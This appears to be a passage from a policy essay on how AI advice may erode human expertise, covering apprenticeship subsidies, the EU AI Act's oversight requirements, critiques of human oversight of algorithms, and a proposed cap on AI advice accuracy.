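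Economists who study apprenticeship suggest training subsidies, which put the burden on taxpayers instead of patients. Much of the money may go to firms that would have trained people anyway. Suppose a government pays $30,000 for each of 10,000 trainees, and firms would have hired 7,000 of them without the subsidy. The government then spends $300 million to add 3,000 trainees, or $100,000 for each. It could reduce this waste by limiting subsidies to skills that pass the two tests, and by paying part of the money only when a trainee passes an exam without AI.

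The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets rules for AI systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in hiring, education and public benefits. Once these rules apply, developers will have to design such systems so that people can understand their limits, override them and stop them. Organisations that use the systems will have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

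Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies that required people to oversee government algorithms, and argued that people mostly can't do what such policies expect. When they can't, their oversight can make a faulty system look safe. The AI Act requires overseers to be competent but doesn't require them to regularly do the work unaided, so their competence could fade while they hold the job. The benefits officer with three and a half minutes per case might have training and authority but no time to use them.

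The most radical proposal, based on a model by Acemoglu and colleagues, is to limit how accurate AI advice may be. MIT's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026) sets out a temporary ban on AI agents, which would let people rebuild their shared knowledge until it was above the tipping point, followed by a permanent cap on accuracy to keep them learning.

A cap on accuracy would make some people's advice worse today to protect knowledge that others may need later. The case for a cap depends on a result nobody has yet confirmed. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) points out that greater accuracy does harm in the model only under certain conditions, such as when people's effort drops sharply enough. Researchers would have to measure these conditions in a particular profession before a regulator could choose a cap. The regulator would also have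 to stop people from using a more accurate system from abroad.

The cap makes the least sense for medicine, where worse advice would do the most harm and compulsory training already keeps people learning. MIT also mentions public forums, professional networks and open collections, which would protect shared knowledge without making anyone's advice less accurate.
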